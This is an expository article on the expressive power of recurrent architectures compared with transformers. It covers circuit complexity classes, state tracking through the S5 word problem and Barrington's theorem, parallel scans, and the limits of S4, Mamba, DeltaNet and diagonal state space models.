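# The expressive power of recurrent architectures compared with transformers

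## The architectures, the tasks and the common scale of power

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its architecture is the structure of its computation, and its weights are the numbers set by training. Since 2017 the dominant architecture has been the transformer, in which each token's representation draws directly on those of all earlier tokens. The older recurrent neural network, or RNN, processes the text once from left to right and carries forward a state of fixed size. The expressive power of an architecture is the set of problems it can solve on inputs of every length, using one fixed setting of its weights for each problem.

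For a long time the comparison had little practical importance, because classical RNNs trained too slowly on long texts to compete, but that has changed. Merrill, Li and colleagues (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026) started from Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its layers with a recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet (GDN). After they trimmed the layer sizes to keep the total number of weights nearly equal, the new model trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early speed tests. Models that mix attention and recurrence are called hybrid models, and *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the released models with recurrent layers of this kind. Even so, Merrill and colleagues saw no consensus that the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching.

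If speed no longer decides between the architectures, what each can compute becomes a reason to choose one over the other. There are theorems about the limits of both on particular tasks. If a standard conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth cannot track every kind of changing state. A recurrent model with bounded memory cannot look up arbitrary items in an arbitrarily long context, and some of the best-known recurrent models also share the transformer's weakness in tracking state.

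### Three update rules

All the models here stack layers, and each layer turns one vector per token, x_1 to x_n, into a new vector per token. One part of the layer mixes information across positions. A small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The architectures differ in the mixing step:

- Softmax attention: o_t = Σ w_{t,i} v_i, summed over all i ≤ t, where w_{t,i} = exp(k_i·q_t) / Σ exp(k_j·q_t)
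- Nonlinear RNN: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)
- Linear RNN: S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + b_t

In attention, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight w_{t,i} is large where the key at position i points in the same direction as the query at position t, and the output is the weighted average of the values. (Practical versions also divide k·q by a constant.) The layer has to keep the keys and values of the entire context, and training compares all pairs of positions, so computation grows with the square of the context length. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) attributes both the effectiveness and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress the context at all. A recurrent layer compresses the context into a state, and its performance is limited by what that state retains. With a context of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in the Olmo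 3 configuration stores 512 MiB, while the GDN layer of Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 MiB.

The classical RNN is nonlinear. In its simplest form, f multiplies the old state and the new input by fixed matrices, adds the results and sets negative entries to zero. The LSTM, the best-known nonlinear RNN, adds gates that control what enters and leaves the state. In a linear RNN, the transition matrix A_t and the new term b_t can depend on the current token in arbitrarily complicated ways, but the old state enters the update only through multiplication by A_t. The state S_t is usually a matrix, and the output is read from it as o_t = S_tᵀ q_t.

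This looks remote from attention, yet a line of algebra connects them. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced exp(k·q) by a product φ(k)·φ(q), where φ maps a vector to another vector of finite length. The query then comes out of the sum:

Σ (φ(k_i)·φ(q_t)) v_i = (Σ φ(k_i) v_iᵀ)ᵀ φ(q_t)

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the layer only needs to store a running total of φ(k_i) v_iᵀ. The exponential corresponds to a φ of infinite length, so ordinary softmax attention cannot be reduced to a fixed-size state in this way. Later versions mostly drop both φ and the denominator, which leaves linear attention: S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ.

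State space models reach the same form from control theory. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, which starts from a continuous system h′ = Ah + Bx and divides time into steps. This gives h_t = A̅h_{t−1} + B̅x_t, with the same two matrices at every token. Because the matrices are constant, S4 cannot weight tokens by their content. Mamba computes the step length and B from the current token, and since A̅ depends on the step length, the transition also changes with the token. A̅ is diagonal in Mamba, so the transition can only grow or shrink each coordinate of the state separately.

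DeltaNet fixes a different problem, which is that linear attention can add to its state but cannot erase from it. Suppose the layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and later stores the value 7 under the same key. Linear attention changes its state from (5, 0) to (12, 0), so a query for that key returns 12. DeltaNet first multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, which for β = 1 sets the component along k to zero, and then adds the new value, so the query returns 7. A β between 0 and 1 replaces only part of the old value. GDN also multiplies the whole state by a factor α between 0 and 1, which shrinks everything stored in it.

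| Layer | Transition matrix A_t | New term b_t |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | k_t v_tᵀ |
| S4 | the same matrix at every token | B̅x_t, with B̅ fixed |
| Mamba | diagonal, entries between 0 and 1, computed from the token | B̅_t x_t, with B̅_t computed from the token |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | β_t k_t v_tᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) | β_t k_t v_tᵀ |

Newer designs fit the same table. *StateFlow* (2026) describes both linear attention and state space models with one such rule. The transition is a multiple of the identity matrix in Mamba-2, and a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction in Kimi Delta Attention.

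### Why a linear update runs in parallel

During training, the whole text is available in advance and a GPU can carry out many operations at once, so the time needed depends on the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. This chain is short for attention. A recurrence seems to need a chain with one step per token, and the obvious way to compute a nonlinear RNN does need one that long.

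A linear recurrence doesn't have to be computed one step at a time, because its steps can be merged. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the step x → A_1x + b_1 followed by x → A_2x + b_2 is the single step x → A_2A_1x + (A_2b_1 + b_2), which has the same form and takes no more room to write down. For example, suppose the state is a single number and the four steps are x → 2x + 1, x → −x + 3, x → x + 4 and x → 3x. Computed in order from 0, the states are 1, 2, 6 and 18. In parallel, one processor merges the first two steps into x → −2x + 2 while another merges the last two into x → 3x + 12. Merging those two results gives x → −6x + 18, which sends 0 to 18. This takes two rounds instead of four, and a second sweep fills in the states in between. The number of rounds in this procedure,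 called the parallel scan, grows like the logarithm of the number of tokens, so a million tokens need about 20 rounds per sweep.

One merge in the scan takes about H³ operations for an unrestricted H × H transition matrix and about H for a diagonal one, according to *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026). Designers therefore restrict A_t, and their choice of restriction determines much of the model's expressive power. Practical code also departs from the textbook scan, because writing out a full matrix state for every token creates unnecessary memory traffic. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the text into chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, process each chunk with attention-like matrix products and pass the state from one chunk to the next. With 1.3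 billion weights on one GPU, their DeltaNet trained much faster than Mamba, and all the linear-time models they timed overtook the transformer in training speed on longer sequences.

Nonlinear steps do not merge this way. Squaring a number twice gives a fourth power, and twenty squarings give a polynomial of degree over a million. Newton's method, applied to the whole sequence, gets around this. It guesses the states at all positions at once, replaces f near each guess by its best linear approximation, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan, and repeats with the improved guesses. Gonzalez and colleagues note that it always reaches the exact answer within n repetitions, but n repetitions would save no time, and each full Newton repetition requires merges that take on the order of H³ operations. *ParaRNN* (2025) trains nonlinear RNNs for language modelling with this method, and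 the thesis *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) works out when the method is worth using. So nonlinear RNNs can sometimes run in parallel, though not in an obvious way, and whether they can in general is a question about circuits.

### What expressive power leaves out

The definition of expressive power requires one setting of the weights to work at every input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a strict version, in which an architecture solves a problem if a single model gives the correct output for every possible input. Real context windows are finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), mentions 256,000 tokens as an example but treats the length as unlimited, as theorists do with simple automata. Without that idealization, the question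 of what an architecture can express would be nearly trivial, since a large enough network could store a table of answers for all inputs up to any fixed length.

Expressive power is separate from learnability. A positive result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. A negative result constrains training more strongly, since no data set or training method will produce a model that is right at all lengths. A trained model may well be right up to some length, though, and that may be all a user needs.

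The definitions of expressive power do not establish that a more expressive architecture will score higher on benchmarks. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues argue that designers should make an architecture as expressive as possible while keeping it trainable and scalable, a view they call the expressivity thesis. They also concede that it is not obvious why the ability to solve a few formal problems should improve scores on a general knowledge test.

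### Two tasks by hand

State tracking means computing the current state of a system from its starting state and an ordered list of updates. For example, five cups, A to E, might stand in places 1 to 5. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 3 changes the row from ABCDE to CBADE. Swapping those in places 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping those in places 1 and 2 gives BCEDA. Together, the three updates amount to one rearrangement, or permutation, which moves the cup in place 1 to place 5, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 5 to 3, and leaves the cup in place 4 where it was. The order of the updates matters, since doing the first two in reverse order gives BEADC, with cup A in place 3 instead of 5.

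Grouping, however, does not matter. One can work out the combined effect of the first two swaps and then apply the third. A set of updates is a monoid if it has this property, called associativity, and contains every combination of its members and a "do nothing" update. If every update also has an inverse that undoes it, the monoid is a group. The 120 permutations of five cups form a group called S5. The updates to a program variable, such as "set x to 4", form only a monoid, because setting x discards its old value and no other update can undo that.

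*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this vocabulary to define state tracking precisely. The word problem for a finite monoid is to take a sequence of its elements, of any length, and multiply them into a single element. A simple example is a light switch with two updates, "leave it" and "flip it". Its word problem is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The standard hard case is the word problem for S5, the group of permutations of five objects. It is relevant to more than shuffled cups, because the paper shows that any instance can be encoded as a list of chess moves, each given only as a starting square and a target square, or as a simple program that repeatedly swaps the values of five variables.

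Recall is the retrieval of an item from earlier in the context when it is needed later. The example in *Olmo Hybrid* is again a program. It defines a list of bits, sets a variable a to an index and then requires the value of bits[a]. With the list 0, 1, 1, 0 and a = 2, counting from zero, the answer is 1. An attention layer can do this in one step if its keys encode positions. The query for position 2 matches one key, nearly all the weight falls on it, and the output is the value stored there. A recurrent layer reads the list before the index, so it has to keep every bit in its state, and a bounded state cannot hold them all once the list is long enough.

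### Circuits as the common scale

Comparing an attention layer with a matrix recurrence requires a measure of power that isn't specific to either. The older classification of languages by grammars and automata suits machines that compute step by step. A transformer computes in a fixed number of wide parallel stages, and Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that Boolean circuits are a better match for this kind of computation.

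A circuit is a network of gates without loops that takes bits as input. Each gate computes a simple function of its inputs (AND, OR, NOT or majority vote), and the last gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. If every gate computes as soon as its inputs arrive, depth is the parallel running time. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem needs a separate circuit for each input length n. Usually, the size may grow only polynomially with n, and one simple algorithm must generate all the circuits.

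| Class | What it contains | An example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | constant depth, gates with any number of inputs, majority gates allowed | parity |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n, gates with two inputs | the S5 problem |
| PNC1 | log-depth circuits that add, subtract and multiply numbers; the answer is whether the result is positive | the sign of one entry in a long product of 3 × 3 integer matrices |
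| L | step-by-step computation with memory proportional to log n | following arrows through a graph with at most one arrow out of each node |
| NC2 | depth proportional to (log n)², gates with two inputs | the determinant of an integer matrix |
| P | any computation with a polynomial number of steps | evaluating a given circuit on a given input |

Every class in the table contains the one above it. Majority gates can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, in a circuit whose depth does not grow with n. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the bits are ones. The circuit runs this test for every k in parallel, and a few more gates use the results to check whether the count is odd. This works because parity depends only on the number of ones, not their order, whereas there is no known way to reduce the S5 problem to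 counting.

The S5 problem is in NC1 for the same reason that the scan works. A circuit can compose neighbouring permutations in pairs, then compose the results in the same way, until one permutation remains after log n rounds. S5 has only 120 permutations, so each composition takes a small circuit of fixed size.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) translates the depths into running times. For contexts between 64,000 and a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20 and (log n)² is 256 to 400. The paper sets the limit for efficient parallelism at logarithmic depth. TC0 meets this limit because a majority vote among n bits takes about log n layers of two-input gates. PNC1 nearly meets it, since the best known conversion to such gates multiplies the depth by an extra factor of about 3 at these lengths. These figures leave out constant factors, so they can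 be used to rank designs but not to predict running times in seconds on a GPU.

Membership in a class only puts an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. To show that a problem is also among the hardest in its class, theorists prove that it is complete, meaning that it belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class can be turned into it by a translation that takes very little computation. The examples given for NC1, PNC1, L and P are all complete for their classes. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the S5 problem is complete for NC1, so a TC0 circuit family for shuffling five cups would yield one for every problem in NC1, including the evaluation of arbitrary Boolean formulas.

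Almost all researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved that any two neighboring classes in the chain differ. Merrill and colleagues point out that no problem in P is known for certain to lie outside TC0. The claim that transformers cannot solve the S5 problem therefore assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. This conjecture carries weight because its failure would overturn much of what the field expects about parallel computation. The limit on recall needs no conjecture, because it follows from counting how many different lists a bounded state can tell apart.

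### Why the number format matters

Because circuits work on bits and neural networks work on numbers, each of these results also depends on how many bits represent each number. With a fixed number of bits, an attention layer cannot average evenly over a context of n tokens once n is large enough, because the weight 1/n rounds to zero. Merrill and colleagues therefore assume log precision, meaning the number of bits grows in proportion to log n. Other theorists allow polynomially many bits, which can change the result greatly. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues show that log-precision nonlinear RNNs can solve only problems in L, but that with polynomial precision the same networks can solve P-complete problems.

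*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple solution to parity in which a linear RNN adds up the ones and the output stage takes the remainder after division by 2. After t tokens the count needs log₂(t + 1) bits, so the solution works under log precision but fails under fixed precision. Even when the solution is expressible, it is hard for a network to learn, because the remainder keeps alternating between 0 and 1 as the count grows.

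How a model rounds its arithmetic can affect which tasks it can solve. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear RNN cannot decide parity at all lengths in finite precision if its transition matrices have only nonnegative eigenvalues. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* then constructs a GDN with only nonnegative eigenvalues that recognizes strings of even length, which is parity on a string of ones. The two results are compatible because the first proof treats multiplication inside the recurrence as exact, while the second rounds each product to a fixed grid and uses the rounding error to make the state alternate. Rounding also makes arithmetic non-associative, so a scan and a step-by-step run of the same recurrence can differ in their last digits. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming associative arithmetic.

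## Why a fixed-depth transformer cannot track every kind of state

A transformer with 32 layers passes its input through those 32 layers whether the input has ten tokens or a million. The upper bound on transformers rests on a proof that a constant-depth circuit can compute whatever a layer computes, so a single layer can't carry out a long chain of dependent steps. Without this limit on each layer, the fixed number of layers would not be enough to rule out state tracking.

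### From layers to circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, translate a log-precision transformer into a circuit piece by piece. For an input of length n, the vector at each position takes up c·log₂ n bits for some constant c, so it has only n^c possible values. The circuit can therefore compute any function of the vector with a lookup table. The table has one AND gate per possible value, which outputs 1 when the vector has that value. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. With a row of NOT gates at the bottom, the table has depth 3 and polynomial size, however complicated the function is.

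One attention head and the feed-forward network after it take five stages:

1. For every pair of positions, a table computes the attention score.
2. For every position, a circuit adds up its n scores.
3. A table divides each score by that sum and multiplies the result by the value vector.
4. A circuit adds up the n weighted values.
5. A table computes the feed-forward network.

If adding n numbers takes depth D, each layer has depth 9 + 2D. Attention heads run in parallel, so having several does not add depth. A network with d layers has total depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d, including the step that turns tokens into vectors. The input length n does not appear in this formula and affects only the size of the circuit, which stays polynomial.

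The two additions are the only stages that combine information from all n positions, and they are where the circuit needs majority gates. The table in the first stage could hold any other score function instead of softmax, so a redesigned attention score would be subject to the same bound. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a single algorithm, using memory proportional to log n, can write out the circuits for all input lengths. Without such an algorithm, a family of circuits could contain answers that no algorithm can compute.

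Transformers stay in TC0 even with polynomial precision. The lookup tables in the earlier proof would be too large for n-bit numbers, which have 2^n possible values, so Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, replaces them with arithmetic. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits, and they can also compute the sum or product of n such numbers. To compute the exponential in softmax, Chiang writes x as k·log 2 + r, with r between 0 and log 2, so that exp x = 2^k · exp r, and approximates exp r by adding up the terms r^i/i!. The number of terms needed grows in proportion to the number of bits, so this takes a polynomial number of products followed by a sum. Chiang concedes that nobody could compute with numbers this long in practice, but the result shows that the limit doesn't come from the low precision assumed in the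 earlier proof.

TC0 is only an upper bound on what fixed-depth transformers can compute, and it may be a loose one. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists the conjecture that TC0 contains problems that softmax transformers cannot solve. So knowing that a problem is in TC0 does not show that a transformer can solve it.

### Why five objects

The bound limits state tracking only if some state-tracking problem lies outside TC0. The best candidate comes from a theorem in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*. Barrington (1986) proved that a machine that can remember only which of five states it is in can solve every problem in NC1, if it may read the input bits repeatedly in a fixed order. This surprised complexity theorists because those problems include deciding whether most of the input bits are ones, which appears to require a count. The theorem turns any NC1 problem into a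 list of permutations of the five cups, with length polynomial in n.

Barrington later gave a short version of the proof in a comment on *Barrington's Theorem* (2008), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof converts a Boolean formula into a list of permutations, each of which depends on a single input bit. Applied in order, the permutations leave the cups in place if the formula is false and move them in one cycle through all five places if it is true. A one-bit formula needs one permutation. To negate a formula, the proof appends the inverse of the cycle to its list, so that the cups stay in place when the original formula is true and move in a cycle when it is false. Adding a fixed rearrangement at the start and its inverse at the end can convert any five-place cycle into any other.

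The difficult case is AND. Suppose the list P produces the cycle α if formula C is true, and the list Q produces the cycle β if formula D is true. Let P′ and Q′ be lists that produce the inverse cycles under the same conditions. The list for "C and D" is P, Q, P′, Q′. If C is false, P and P′ do nothing, and Q′ undoes whatever Q did. If D is false, P′ undoes P. If both are true, the result is α, β, α⁻¹, β⁻¹, which is called a commutator. Barrington's choice is

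- α: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1
- β: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

The cup that starts in place 1 goes to place 2 under α, back to 1 under β, to 5 under α⁻¹ and to 3 under β⁻¹. Tracing the other four cups the same way gives 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1, which is again a cycle through all five places. The output has the same form as the inputs, so the same construction works at the next level of the formula. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a formula of depth c·log₂ n needs at most n^(2c) permutations.

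The construction fails with fewer than five cups. With three cups, every commutator is a rotation or does nothing. Rotations commute with each other, so a commutator of two commutators always does nothing, and an AND of two ANDs would come out false regardless of the input. With four cups, the same failure occurs one level later. With five, it never occurs, because the commutators generate the 60 even permutations (those that take an even number of swaps), and the commutators of those 60 generate the same 60 again. A group is solvable if repeatedly taking commutators eventually leaves only the element that does nothing. Equivalently, a solvable group can be built up in steps from commutative groups.

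Those steps also make solvable groups easy for shallow circuits. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe how this works for three objects. Every permutation of three cups is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, possibly followed by one particular swap. Moving that swap past a later rotation reverses the rotation's direction. The final arrangement therefore depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd and on the remainder when the sum of the rotations is divided by 3. In that sum, a rotation counts as negative if it comes after an odd number of swaps. Majority gates can compute both quantities by counting, at constant depth.

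Any problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve in one pass is either complete for NC1 or belongs to ACC0, a class inside TC0. Chiang uses this to determine almost completely which of these problems a simplified transformer can solve. In this transformer, attention averages over the positions with the highest score. With suitable position encodings, it can solve every such problem in ACC0, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, it can solve none of the NC1-complete ones.

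If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the S5 problem at every length, every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0. So if the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

### Chess, code and coins

The practical importance of this result depends on how often the S5 problem appears in tasks other than shuffling cups. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* gives three examples.

In the chess version, a black rook stands on a8 and black queens stand on b8 to e8. The input gives only the starting and target squares of each move. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. A rook and a queen can both make all these moves, so the squares alone do not identify the moving piece. Any permutation of the five pieces is a series of swaps, and each swap becomes a fixed list of moves, so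 a model that can tell whether the rook ends on a8 can answer a question about S5. The usual chess notation, which names the type of piece, may make tracking easier.

The code version is a list of five values, such as [0, 0, 1, 0, 0], followed by lines that each swap two entries. In the story version, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and they make a series of trades. Following only the odd coin is essentially as hard as tracking the whole permutation, because a circuit that could follow one coin could follow each of the five in parallel, and the combined results would give the permutation.

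Small changes in format can remove the difficulty. Merrill and colleagues note that the format of Kim and Schuster's earlier entity-tracking benchmark is not NC1-complete. An instruction such as "set x to 4" is also easy, because an attention head can find the most recent assignment to x and ignore everything before it. The hard cases involve long runs of updates that rearrange at least five things. Such runs are easy to write down, but that doesn't show how common they are in ordinary text.

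### Merging updates in a tree

A transformer can still handle the S5 problem up to a given length with fewer layers than updates. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of updates. One shortcut works for every machine with finitely many states, and it uses the same merging as the parallel scan. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it, and the feed-forward network composes the two updates. Each position attends two places back in the second layer, four in the third, and so on. After k layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^k updates, so seven layers are enough for 100 updates. The network computes the effect of whole blocks of updates and applies the result to the starting state at the end, without computing most of the intermediate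 states.

For solvable groups and the corresponding monoids, Liu and colleagues construct shortcuts whose depth does not depend on the input length. They break the machine down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten, and a single layer can simulate either of these. The counters need to take remainders, which a standard feed-forward network has no built-in way to do, so the construction widens the network in proportion to the input length unless it has a periodic activation function such as a sine.

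Trained transformers do find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tracking tasks, using sequences of 100 updates. For every task, including the S5 problem, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. This is consistent with the upper bound, because the length was fixed and the deeper models had enough layers to combine the updates in a tree. When Liu and colleagues tested longer inputs on parity and bracket matching, the transformers' accuracy fell sharply, while an LSTM made no errors.

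Li and colleagues looked inside such models to find out which algorithm they had learned. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, and trained it further to output the current arrangement after each of 100 permutations of three or five objects. In one test, they changed the first permutation in the input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original internal vectors for the first t positions at one layer. If this brought back the right answer, the model was still using information from those positions at that layer. If the model combines the permutations in a tree, the number of positions that have to be restored should roughly double from layer to layer, and it did.

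Some of the models used only the tree. Others first worked out whether the total permutation was even or odd, which requires only counting and rules out half the possible answers, and then used a tree-like procedure for the rest. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one method to the other. Both types were accurate up to roughly their training length and then failed abruptly, though the models that used only the tree generally did better on longer sequences.

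Li and colleagues found no sign that any model updated the state one step at a time. They also found no sign of the constant-depth method for three objects, which is more surprising because that method needs no extra layers for longer inputs. So the distinction between solvable and non-solvable groups may affect what models learn in training less than it affects what circuits can compute. These tests identify patterns that an algorithm would leave behind, which is weaker evidence than recovering the algorithm itself. The models were also trained on the correct state after every update. It is still unknown whether a language model uses the same tree when it reads a story.

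### The unproved conjecture

The conditional result applies only if TC0 and NC1 are different. AI models have recently settled several old questions in complexity theory, so the status of this conjecture is worth checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolve 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript proves L = RL = BPL, so random bits add no power to computation with logarithmic memory. Those classes all contain NC1, but the theorem does not separate any of them from TC0.

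In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound on the size of algebraic circuits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these circuits build polynomials out of variables and constants by addition and multiplication. The theorem shows that the permanent, which is the determinant without its minus signs, needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the lower bounds as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) from Anthropic and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) from OpenAI. These results don't settle the S5 problem, which concerns a different kind of circuit. Small circuits for it are already known, and the open question is whether they can be made shallow.

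The latest explicit statement about Boolean circuits is from August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that whether TC0 equals P was an open question. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have settled that question too, because NC1 is contained in P. No proof or refutation of that separation seems to have appeared between then and early December. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

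If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the argument that transformers cannot track every kind of state would no longer hold, but they might still be unable to do so. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* conjectures that a transformer of fixed width falls short of TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that training transformers could provide evidence about whether TC0 equals NC1. If a transformer perfectly solved a problem thought to be outside TC0, on harder instances than it had trained on, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0. The failures of trained models on long S5 inputs are only weak evidence that the S5 problem is outside TC0, since the same models also fail on problems known to be in TC0.

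### Is any real input long enough?

The more practical objection is that the theorem is true but doesn't matter at the input lengths models handle. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their bound applies only once n is large enough, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily on small inputs. With the tree, twenty merging layers cover 2^20 updates, about a million, and large language models often have more layers than that. A single forward pass could therefore, in principle, track five cups across an entire context window.

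A transformer can track state by merging blocks of updates in a tree, but each doubling of the length needs another merging layer. Its layers do not share weights, so each one has to learn to compose permutations separately. A model trained on at most 100 updates is never trained to merge blocks of 128, which would explain why the models of Li and colleagues broke down close to their training length. A recurrent network applies the same update rule at every step, so what it learns on short inputs can carry over to long ones. The transformer also needs its layers for other work. If the updates are written in English or Python, for example, it has to work out what they are before it can merge them.

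Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers a model needed to reach 90% accuracy at a given sequence length. They tested three groups with 60 elements each, so that only the structure of the group would differ: the even permutations of five objects, a solvable group in which order also matters, and addition modulo 60. On the two groups where order matters, transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, while a simple RNN needed only one layer at every tested length. The solvable group is in TC0, so the transformers' trouble with it must come either from a limit tighter than TC0 or from the difficulty of learning a constant-depth solution, but the experiment does not show which.

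The objection therefore rules out one reading of the theorem, that a deep transformer must fail on a program with fifty swaps. If the conjecture holds, the theorem shows that no fixed network of this kind contains a general procedure for such programs, and that longer ones eventually require more depth. The bound applies only to a single pass through the network, so it does not cover a model that writes out intermediate states before it answers.

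## Which linear recurrences can track state

A recurrent layer applies one update per token, so the argument against transformers does not automatically extend to it. State tracking has the same form, starting with a state and applying a list of updates in order. But a linear RNN can only apply updates that its transition matrices can represent. S4 and Mamba restrict these matrices so much that they are no better than attention at tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long shuffle. Some other designs need only a small change to track them.

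### Why S4 and Mamba stay in TC0

Starting from a zero state, the recurrence S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + b_t unrolls into a sum:

S_t = b_t + A_t b_{t−1} + A_t A_{t−1} b_{t−2} + … + A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_2 b_1

A circuit can compute all the terms at once and add them with majority gates, as it does for attention. How hard the layer is to compute therefore depends on the products of transition matrices. Merrill and colleagues prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that any fixed stack of such layers is in TC0 if constant-depth threshold circuits can compute these products at log precision.

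S4 uses the same matrix at every token, so each product is a power of one matrix, and constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) can compute powers of a matrix of fixed size. Mamba's matrices change with the token, but they are diagonal, and diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry. Multiplying a thousand 16 × 16 diagonal matrices therefore amounts to 16 separate products of a thousand numbers, which TC0 circuits can also compute. The same argument covers matrices of the form W diag(a_t) W⁻¹ with a fixed W, because each W⁻¹ cancels the W next to it. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither S4 nor Mamba can solve the S5 problem.

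Albert Gu and colleagues showed in 2021 that linear state space layers can simulate any RNN. The two results are compatible because the earlier one allows infinitely many layers.

Merrill and colleagues also trained S4 and Mamba on the three 60-element groups they used for transformers. On the two groups where order matters, both models needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers did too, and they needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba at each length, and often more. Merrill and colleagues then made one change to S4, letting every entry of the transition matrix depend on the current token. A single layer of this model, IDS4, learned all three groups at every length they tested.

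A single layer with unrestricted transition matrices can simulate any machine with finitely many states, including the one for S5. Suppose the machine has N states, and the layer represents state j by a vector with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. For each token, column j of the transition matrix has a 1 in the row for the state the machine moves to from state j, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the vector by this matrix carries out one step of the machine. Merging dense matrices in the parallel scan takes a lot of computation, so most later work looks for matrices that are more expressive than diagonal ones but need less computation than dense ones.

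### What diagonal models can track

The TC0 bound depends on an unproved conjecture and does not determine which problems inside TC0 a diagonal model can solve. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) settles both points for groups, assuming a fixed number of bits. It shows that one layer can track a group only if the group is commutative, meaning that the order of its updates makes no difference. This holds even if the diagonal entries are complex numbers that depend on the token in any way, and any function can be used to read the answer from the state.

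Diagonal matrices commute, but updates that use them may not, because each update also adds the term b_t. The result therefore does not follow from the commuting matrices alone. For example, suppose the state is a single number h, and one token applies h → −h while another applies h → −h + 2. Applying the first and then the second gives h + 2, while the reverse order gives h − 2, even though both updates multiply h by −1.

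The proof shows that such updates are useless for tracking a group forever. In each coordinate, a token applies h → λh + b, and there are three cases:

- If λ has size less than 1, repeating the token pulls h toward a fixed value. In a finite group, some number of repetitions of any update has no overall effect, so the right answer stays the same while the coordinate forgets everything it held. The model must still answer correctly, so it did not need that coordinate.
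- If λ has size greater than 1, or λ = 1 and b is not zero, repetition makes h grow until it overflows, and the same argument applies.
- If λ has size 1 but is not 1 itself, the token rotates h around a center in the complex plane. In the example above, both tokens are half-turns, one around 0 and the other around 1. Rotations around different centers can combine into a shift, here by 2, and repeating the shift makes h overflow.

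The only useful coordinates that remain are those where all tokens rotate around the same center, and such rotations commute.

More layers help because a later layer can choose its rotation based on an earlier layer's state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that k layers can track a group exactly when it has a subnormal series of length k with commutative factors. This is a chain of k steps from the whole group down to the "do nothing" element, in which each step splits off a commutative part. For three cups, the chain goes from all six permutations to the three rotations and then to "do nothing". The first step splits off whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the second splits off the sum of rotations modulo 3.

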